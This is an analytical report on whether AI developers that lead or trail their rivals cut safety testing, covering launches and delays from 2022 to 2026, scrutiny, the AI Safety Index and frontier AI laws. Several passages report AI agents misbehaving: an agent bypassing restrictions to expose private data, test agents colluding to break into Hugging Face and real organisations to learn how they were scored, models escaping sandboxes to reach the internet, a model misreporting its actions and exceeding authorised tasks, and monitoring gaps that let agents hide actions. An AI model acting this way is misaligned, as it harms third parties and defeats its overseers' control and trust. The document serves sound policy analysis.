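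In September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had postponed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". In the full post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), he argued that people avoid agents that do not do what they ask, and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. He concluded that each company has enough reason to be careful without an agreement.

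Muse, which Meta postponed, was an agent, an assistant that can read a user's email, make payments and book travel, though some press reports described it as a model. Meta had released a model with a similar name, Muse Spark, in April. Vishal Shah, who runs Meta's AI products, told Reuters that Meta delayed the agent's launch that same month because it needed better security, according to BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments*. Meta spent the time on protections such as a second agent that monitors what the first one plans to do.

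This counts against the view that laggards always hurry. Meta was behind on capability, and five months is longer than the gap between most American developers. The limited liability argument makes it less surprising, because Meta is rich and, after paying a $5 billion penalty in the United States in 2019, had a lot to lose from another privacy scandal.

It is less clear how careful Meta was. In the week of the launch, an employee reported that Muse had got round its restrictions and exposed private photographs. By November the app had more than 10 million downloads, and Reuters had seen more than two dozen internal posts about its misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* describes an agent that read messages in the encrypted app Signal without the user knowingly giving it access. Another employee received bank balances that were not his. Meta called these "isolated incidents" and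 said that Muse had invented many of the messages that seemed to come from other people's accounts. Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented them.

Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does, which weakens Zuckerberg's argument about liability. A company may also describe a delay as a safety measure when the product does not work yet. Employees were still complaining about reliability at launch, so Meta probably spent part of the five months on ordinary repairs. Even so, Meta waited when it could have released a worse product in April.

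### Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but at first gave it only to early testers and approved cybersecurity specialists, to keep it from hackers. It also gave the US government early access. Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026) dates the general release to 13 October. In the meantime Google strengthened its protections against misuse, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

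Google had trailed OpenAI and Anthropic for most of the year. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reported that Argon took first place on the Vals Index, with 68.9 per cent against 67.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The restriction therefore kept a possible front-runner off the market for 13 days. A rich developer that is behind can compete on price instead of on testing time, and Google afterwards sold Argon at half the standard price until the end of November to attract customers.

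Google's reporting had also changed since the six-page card of 2025. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 217 pages in the safety report. He approves of the length but finds that the report often concentrates on the wrong details, and that Google chose whichever older model made Argon look better in each comparison. The length doesn't prove that Google tested for longer, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and such testing takes more work than writing.

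Google's competitive position changed little between early 2025 and 2026, so it cannot explain why the company became more open. Government pressure and the example of rivals are more likely reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI had already restricted some of their models, and in June the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google had also signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires a safety report for the most capable models.

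### Launches in the last weeks of 2026

On 10 November, Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which is unusually good evidence of his company's position. He planned a limited release to users of Grok Bot that week, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He said he was waiting because engineers were still improving the model's performance. The delay shows that a company that is behind does not always release whatever it has, though safety was not the reason for it.

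On 4 December the Chinese company MiniMax launched M4, a model for programming and long tasks, and said it would publish the weights later. The same day, news came that DeepSeek had published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, which covers a model's whole life from development onwards. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek公开AI风险管理政策；MiniMax M4 上线，面向长时间编程和智能体任务* (2026) reports both. DeepSeek is one of several laggards that disclosed more about safety without having caught up on capability, though publishing a policy does not show that a company follows it.

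It is too early to say that these launches were careful. The public learned about the warnings over Bard a month after its launch, and about OpenAI's warning to Microsoft four months after the Bing launch. In both cases the evidence came from employees or partners who talked to reporters.

The table rates how strong the evidence is that each developer skipped or shortened a step. Only Google with Bard, DeepSeek with R1 and SpaceX with Grok 4.8 were behind on all three parts of the rule, and the evidence of a cut is strong only for Bard.

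| Launch | Position | Step cut | Evidence of a cut | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Behind in search, ahead on capability | Further training that OpenAI had advised | Fairly strong | Catching up in search |
| Bard, March 2023 | Behind in chatbots, ahead in search | Reviewers' and testers' objections overruled | Strong | Catching up, or defending search |
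| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Behind | None documented, but safeguards were weak | Weak | Other priorities |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Behind on users, ahead on capability at launch | Model card 22 days late, full report three months late | Strong for reporting, weak for testing | Catching up or attitude |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Behind on capability, unclear on users | None documented | None | Does not apply |
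| Grok 4, July 2025 | Behind on users, first on one capability index | No safety report until August | Strong for reporting, weak for testing | Attitude |
| Muse agent, September 2026 | Behind on capability | None clear; launched after five months' delay with known faults | Weak | Does not apply |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Behind before launch, about level after it | None documented; 13 days of restricted access | None | Does not apply |
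| Grok 4.8, November 2026 | Behind | None documented | Too early to judge | Does not apply |

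## AI launches and delays by developers at the front, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have built most of the top-ranked models since 2022, but only GPT-4, in March 2023, came from a clear leader. The top companies have usually been close to level since 2024, so the two companies' launches offer little evidence of what developers do when they are clearly ahead.

### Two chatbots in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot called Claude. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to continue safety testing instead of releasing it, to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive".

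OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that after word of Anthropic's chatbot spread inside OpenAI, managers told staff to launch one within weeks. OpenAI made the final decision two weeks before the launch. According to The Verge's history of ChatGPT, which TechYes (2024) reproduces, much of the system already existed, but nobody had tested its security weaknesses. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and concentrated on red teaming. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison.

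OpenAI had two weeks to prepare ChatGPT and probably tested it less than it would have without competition from Anthropic, which had nothing on sale at the time. But OpenAI also expected few users, which gave it less reason to test for long, regardless of its rivals. Employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days.

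The claim that Anthropic delayed Claude to avoid a race comes mainly from Amodei, whose company benefits from a reputation for caution. It is still credible, because Anthropic had a finished model and let a rival take the market. But this motive explains only part of the delay, since ChatGPT had started the race by December 2022 and Anthropic did not launch Claude until March 2023, according to NDTV. Anthropic may have spent the months in between on ordinary development.

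Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right not to release his chatbot, though the matter was not clear-cut. His decision did not prevent the race, and if The Atlantic is right, the unreleased chatbot helped to start it, because OpenAI could not see how close Anthropic was to a launch.

### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI took longer to release its stronger model, GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, staff and outside experts tested the model, and OpenAI trained it to refuse dangerous requests more often. One copy of the card from OpenAI gives the length of this work as six months, and another gives it as eight. Eight months would mean that the work began before training ended.

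By the rule for judging launches, OpenAI was ahead on both capability and users.

GPT-4's testing was long, but parts of it were limited. The outside experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, according to the Financial Times (2023). The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found the model ineffective at this, but OpenAI gave the center only earlier versions and did not let it fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task). The released version could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that a reliable judgement would need tests of the final version.

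OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch of GPT-4 might speed up the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI did not wait, though with hindsight it could have done so and kept its lead, because no released model overtook GPT-4 for about a year. The leader in Armstrong's model would have used as much of that lead as it needed for precautions. OpenAI used some of it, but could not know at the time how long its lead was.

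OpenAI prepared ChatGPT in two weeks during the same autumn that it was testing GPT-4, and it faced the same rivals in both cases. Its lead over them therefore cannot explain why it tested GPT-4 for so long. The most likely reason is that OpenAI considered GPT-4 the more dangerous model and still had work to do on it.

### One week with GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, a set of tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Staff ran those tests in one week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set, according to a Washington Post investigation. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and three people told the newspaper that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry.

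OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. A member of its preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". He described preparations that the critics had left out, including practice runs and the booking of human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Managers had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. But he conceded that this was "not the best way to do it", and the company promised to allow more time in future.

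That concession is better evidence than the anonymous complaints because it came from someone defending the company. It shows that the launch date shortened the testing, but not why the leaders chose that date. The timing suggests they wanted to upstage Google, but they may simply have wanted to launch as soon as the model worked.

The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested successive versions from early March to late June. They had about ten weeks before the launch and six after it. Much of their work concerned the model's new ability to hold spoken conversations, which created new risks such as imitating a real person's voice. OpenAI held back spoken conversation at first. It published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch.

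### GPT-4 and GPT-4o compared

These two launches are the closest we have to a comparison of one company in two competitive positions. OpenAI was far ahead when it released GPT-4. By the spring of 2024 it still had the most users, but Perrigo reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model on the market. If developers cut safety most when rivals are level, we would expect OpenAI to have been more careful in 2023 than in 2024, and it seems to have been.

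Comparing six months with one week exaggerates the difference, because the six months include all the safety work on GPT-4 after training, while the week covers one set of tests on GPT-4o. Outside red teaming is a closer comparison. It lasted several months for GPT-4 and about ten weeks before the launch of GPT-4o, with more than 100 people taking part.

The models also differed. In 2023, nobody had experience with a model as capable as GPT-4. GPT-4o only matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, and cost half as much to use. OpenAI had little reason to expect new catastrophic abilities from GPT-4o, and even the employees who complained expected it to pass.

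OpenAI itself had also changed. Its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. By May 2024 many of the newer employees had backgrounds in product development, sales and marketing, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who had led research on controlling future AI systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Any of these changes could have shortened the testing even if OpenAI had kept its lead. The comparison therefore gives some support to the view that close rivals cut safety, but it doesn't provide a good estimate of how much they cut.

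OpenAI had also neglected some safety work while it was ahead. In July 2023 it set up Leike's team, called Superalignment, and promised it a share of the company's computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received what it was promised. GPT-4 was the top-ranked model for most of that period. Customers would soon have noticed if GPT-4 had been badly tested, but they would not have noticed this shortfall because the team was researching systems that did not yet exist.

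### Days instead of months in 2025

OpenAI's promise to allow more time for testing does not seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the short testing time "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

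OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its process more efficient. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The efficiency claim is partly convincing, since a computer can now run some tests in hours instead of weeks. But automated tests don't replace people who look for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and a written policy isn't evidence of how long testers had.

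OpenAI was under unusual pressure because Google had just taken first place on Epoch AI's index, though OpenAI regained the lead with o3. OpenAI still had many more users, so it was level on capability and ahead on product. People familiar with the testing said competition was the reason for the hurry, which nobody said about GPT-4o. But OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, so it could probably have given testers longer by preparing the release version sooner or sharing it earlier.

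### A model for selected partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The model was so good at cyberattacks that Anthropic thought a general release would be irresponsible, according to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences before other developers had similar models.

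Anthropic's limited release is the clearest example of a developer giving up sales because of a danger it found in its own tests, without a public accident to prompt it. The decision could also benefit Anthropic, for example through publicity and grateful business partners. It is less clear that Anthropic was the leader. It did not lead Epoch AI's index of released models at the time, though its unreleased model may have put it in front. Someone relying on public rankings would have recorded this as restraint by a company slightly behind.

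### Break-ins during tests

Three months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused harm outside the company before OpenAI had released anything. While taking a test of their cyberattack skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

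Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview in April, so it was restricting one model's release while making mistakes in its own testing. A company spokesperson said the field needed stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

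Some outside experts asked whether OpenAI had met its own requirements. These include protections against a model deceiving its developers when the company uses that model widely inside its own systems. Fortune (2026) had reported a similar dispute in February, after OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the protections in that case.

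The break-ins show that both companies' containment was too weak, but they don't show that competition was the cause. Hurry can lead to a badly configured test, but so can ordinary error or inexperience, and few people had run tests like these with models this capable.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was delaying its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", a cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's framework that none of its models had reached. The company promised to secure its research environments, monitor more of the written reasoning that models produce as they work, and do more alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.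 *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported that OpenAI had moved resources to safety.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on models it was preparing for release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Access to the model's full cyberattack skills remained restricted to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

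Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Eight days later, it was reported to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two kinds of safety test. GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond the task a user had authorised, for example by trying to use outside tools. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow the development of increasingly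 autonomous systems.

### October to December 2026

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. It resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped by finding unknown flaws in widely used software, then moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

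OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published a review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the protections on its products, but they had not checked the fixes.

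On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The company rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. Its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI planned to give more approved customers access within weeks. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news that it had shelved the previous version. Later that month Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

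### What the delays show

Most of these delays followed an accident. They show that a company reacts to danger it has seen, but not that competition has stopped affecting it, because a company can lengthen a hurried schedule and still be cutting safety.

Some of the delays also had little effect on the developers' competitive position. At the recent pace of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise about 0.4 points in 11 days and about one point in 27 days, the time between the announcement of Astra's delay and its release. Both gains are far smaller than the uncertainty around any model's score. Both companies also continued to sell their existing models. On 23 September, three days into OpenAI's second pause, the Chinese news outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched new models and cut prices on the same day.

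The companies also had selfish reasons to slow down, because some of the consequences of a shared risk fell on them directly. A senator had written to both of them to demand information about their security, and OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI's first pause overlapped with Anthropic's, so neither company lost much ground to the other. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a firm may gain by slowing down if its rival does too, but each company had its own accident to deal with and would probably have paused anyway. In September, the two companies did not both hold back. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, although it added cybersecurity protections that it had previously used only on stronger models, as 吕 also reported.

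OpenAI's shelving of the model is the best evidence that a developer close to its rivals will give up a launch for safety. OpenAI stopped the model after its own tests, before any customer had used it, and went seven weeks without a new flagship while Anthropic and Google released theirs. But customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so OpenAI might have shelved it to protect sales. Stronger evidence would be a company shelving a model that customers would have liked and that endangered only other people, which is closer to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

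The table uses the same ratings as the one for developers that were behind, with a row for the failed tests of 2026.

| Launch or delay | Position | Step cut | Evidence of a cut | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude held back, summer 2022 | Unclear; nothing on sale | None documented | None | Does not apply |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Unclear; stronger model unreleased | Security testing squeezed into two weeks | Fairly strong | Fear of Anthropic's chatbot, and low expectations |
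| GPT-4, March 2023 | Ahead | Outside tests of the final version | Weak | Attitude |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About level on capability, ahead on users | Catastrophic-risk tests squeezed into a week; system card 87 days late | Strong for hurry, weaker for competition as the cause | Launch date, possibly set with Google in mind |
| o3, April 2025 | About level on capability, ahead on users | Testing time reduced to days | Fairly strong | Keeping pace with rivals, and more automated tests |
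| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear; possibly ahead with an unreleased model | None documented; no public release | None | Does not apply |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's failed tests, April to July 2026 | About level on capability | Secure isolation of the agents | Strong for the failure, weak for competition as the cause | Error or hurry |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About level on capability | None documented; released 27 days after OpenAI announced a delay | None | Does not apply |
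| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved September 2026 | About level on capability | None documented | None | Does not apply |
| GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unclear | None documented | Too early to judge | Does not apply |

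## Who is watched: scrutiny of leading and trailing developers

Most of what outsiders know about rushed AI launches comes from employees who talked to reporters, documents that companies published, and tests of finished models. Outsiders have more of this evidence about some companies than others. If they watch leaders more closely than laggards, a laggard is more likely to get away with cutting safety, and the public record makes leaders look worse than they are.

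### Reporters, testers and investigators

Newspapers learned about the hurried testing of Google's Bard and OpenAI's o3 from people who worked on them. Outsiders know about DeepSeek's R1 mostly from tests of the released model, which cannot show whether the company skipped a safety step.

Reporters do cover laggards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the latest edition of a twice-yearly report in which experts grade AI companies on safety. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, led with the poor grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in the previous edition. Some coverage of the latest edition focused on the leaders instead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with weakened safety promises, for which the reviewers had criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company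 Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, put the top-graded company, Anthropic, in a critical headline about the war in Iran. A few articles can't show which companies get more coverage, but they show that a company with a good grade can still get bad publicity.

Independent testers learn most when a company gives them access to its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research used such access to find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that nobody could have found by using ChatGPT. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Opus 5 and, according to Google, also tests Google's models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models without needing an invitation, because anyone can download the weights. Testers are therefore more likely to find faults in how leaders work, while the faults they find in laggards are mostly in the finished product.

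Lawmakers and regulators tend to act after a public controversy, whichever company caused it. A US senator questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents' break-ins, and British and European regulators investigated Grok over the images that undressed people, although xAI was behind its rivals. According to the Future of Life Institute, families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, and a jury found against Meta for $375 million over children's safety. These cases seem to depend more on how many people a product reaches than on where it ranks in capability.

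In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from offering its most powerful technology to foreigners on national security grounds, then lifted the ban 18 days later, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The ban was a response to capability, so a laggard with a weaker model would probably not have faced one.

### The AI Safety Index

Seven researchers and governance experts, including *Safety Not Guaranteed* co-author Robert Trager, graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition of the Index. They used evidence up to 3 June and judged each company on 37 indicators in six areas, against fixed standards rather than against the other companies. The overall score is the average of the six area grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

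| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | No |
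| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Judging by their grades, the leaders appear to be the most careful. On 17 November 2026, four months after this edition came out, the three companies with the best grades held the first three places on the Artificial Analysis index, in the same order. But a company can get a good grade only if it discloses what it does. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little.

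The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helped them, because it gave the reviewers more evidence and counted as one of the indicators.

The grades for current harms depend less on disclosure, because they include safety benchmarks that outsiders can run on many companies' models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed on risk assessment but got a C− on current harms, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. Some of the gap between these two companies and the leaders therefore comes from differences in what they publish. xAI and Mistral failed on current harms too, so limited disclosure alone does not explain their low scores.

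The institute chose companies mainly by capability, using Arena's rankings from April 2026. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten. It did not grade Moonshot AI, which in July was one of six companies with a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. A laggard close to the frontier can therefore escape this kind of scrutiny.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so it cannot monitor every copy. This is a fair defence on some indicators, but Mistral could still test a model before release and publish the results.

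The Index also measures some things other than safety effort. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but a company could reject that policy and still test its models thoroughly. The grades describe how much each company does but not how much more it would do without rivals, so a low grade is not evidence that competition led a company to cut safety.

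### Which developers the law exempts

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws with the same two thresholds. In these laws, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies.

| Law | Models covered | Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | What the largest developers must do |
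|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Over $500 million | The same, and register with the state |
| Illinois, mostly from 2028 | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Over $500 million | The same, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
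| European Union | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | None | Meet the rules for models with "systemic risk" |

The Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places lighter duties on smaller frontier developers than on large ones. A smaller developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but these duties do not require it to test for dangerous abilities. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, say how far outsiders were involved, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

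In New York, frontier developers of any size must report an incident within 72 hours. But under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), only large developers can be fined for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies that only use or build on other companies' models are exempt from the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

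Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result.

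The European threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission could use this power on a laggard whose model was dangerous but took little computing power to train. Even so, the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk. Models trained with far less computing power can still count as general-purpose AI, for which the Commission's guidelines use a rough threshold of 10²³ calculations, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

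All these thresholds measure size, which is only loosely related to position, so a leader's best model could fall below a threshold that a laggard's exceeds. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI used about five times the American compute threshold to train Grok 4, while OpenAI used less than three-quarters of it to train GPT-5, which scored higher on Epoch's capability index. OpenAI's legal total may be higher than Epoch's estimate, because the state laws also count the compute used in all later refinement of a model.

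### How weak scrutiny makes cutting cheaper

A developer deciding whether to cut safety has to multiply the possible penalty by the chance that outsiders find out. The close laggard in the earlier example gained 5.6 by cutting. Any penalty above 7 would deter it if outsiders detected 80 per cent of cuts, but the penalty would have to be above 18.7 if they detected 30 per cent.

The chance of discovery also determines whether a laggard can win customers by being safer. In the example from Han's model, the chance had to be above 37.5 per cent for this to work. A company would do better to be safe if outsiders had an 80 per cent chance of catching it cutting safety, but not if they had a 30 per cent chance.

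Fines probably matter little here. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, even if detection is certain. Lost customers, lawsuits and government bans can cost far more, but they also depend on someone finding out, so the difference in scrutiny still matters.

It is less clear that scrutiny makes companies more careful. Google's safety reports grew much longer after public criticism, but Google also faced pressure from governments. OpenAI does not seem to have kept its promise of more testing time. After Kulp's headline criticised three laggards in December 2025, Meta's grade rose from D to D+ in the next edition of the Index, while xAI and DeepSeek both fell from D to F.

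### How weak scrutiny distorts the record

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have 20 safety lapses in a year. Outsiders find 80 per cent of Alder's lapses and 30 per cent of Birch's, so the public learns of 16 at Alder and 6 at Birch. Alder looks almost three times as careless, although both companies behaved equally badly. If Alder halved its lapses to 10, it would still look worse, with 8 known lapses to Birch's 6.

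The problem is greater when lapses are rare. If each company commits only two, outsiders have a 49 per cent chance of missing both of Birch's but only a 4 per cent chance of missing both of Alder's. We can therefore infer much less from a clean record at Birch than from one at Alder. The 80 and 30 per cent detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so we cannot simply correct the count.

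Companies that publish more give critics more to criticise. OpenAI was the only company in the Index to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of models. It said testers finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the Future of Life Institute criticised this and told OpenAI to assess the risks earlier. Other companies may do the same, or test even later, but critics cannot fault them for what they have not disclosed. New York's law can have a similar effect, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and it is easier to show that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one.

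If an observer counts only known lapses, a company that publishes little will seem to have few. The Index's reviewers usually gave such companies low grades instead. They disagreed about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where some found "not much to evaluate" and others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. Neither approach shows what a company that publishes little does. Outsiders can find weak safeguards without relying on disclosure by running the same test on every company's model, but this doesn't show whether a company skipped its own tests.

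### Should laggards face less scrutiny?

The strongest evidence against a simple bias towards scrutinising leaders is the treatment of xAI and DeepSeek. Both received failing grades, and both attracted investigations or government tests. But both drew attention for unusual reasons, xAI because Elon Musk's social network displayed Grok's failures to the public, and DeepSeek because it was a Chinese company whose model suddenly became popular in the West. Their treatment shows that outsiders notice famous laggards, but it provides little evidence about obscure ones or about what happens inside xAI before a launch.

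A weaker model usually does less harm, so it can make sense to watch leaders more closely even if laggards cut safety more. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but added that such companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future.

That future may come soon after a leader first reaches a dangerous level. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks, in some cases for $50 or less. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026. A developer seven months behind, the average gap that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, would have reached the same dangerous level in about November 2026, while still being a laggard.

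Fixed thresholds partly solve this problem, because laggards will cross them as they use more computing power. But California requires officials to review its definitions every year so that they still describe the frontier. If legislators raise the threshold to follow the leaders, laggards could remain exempt while their models become as capable as those the law originally covered.

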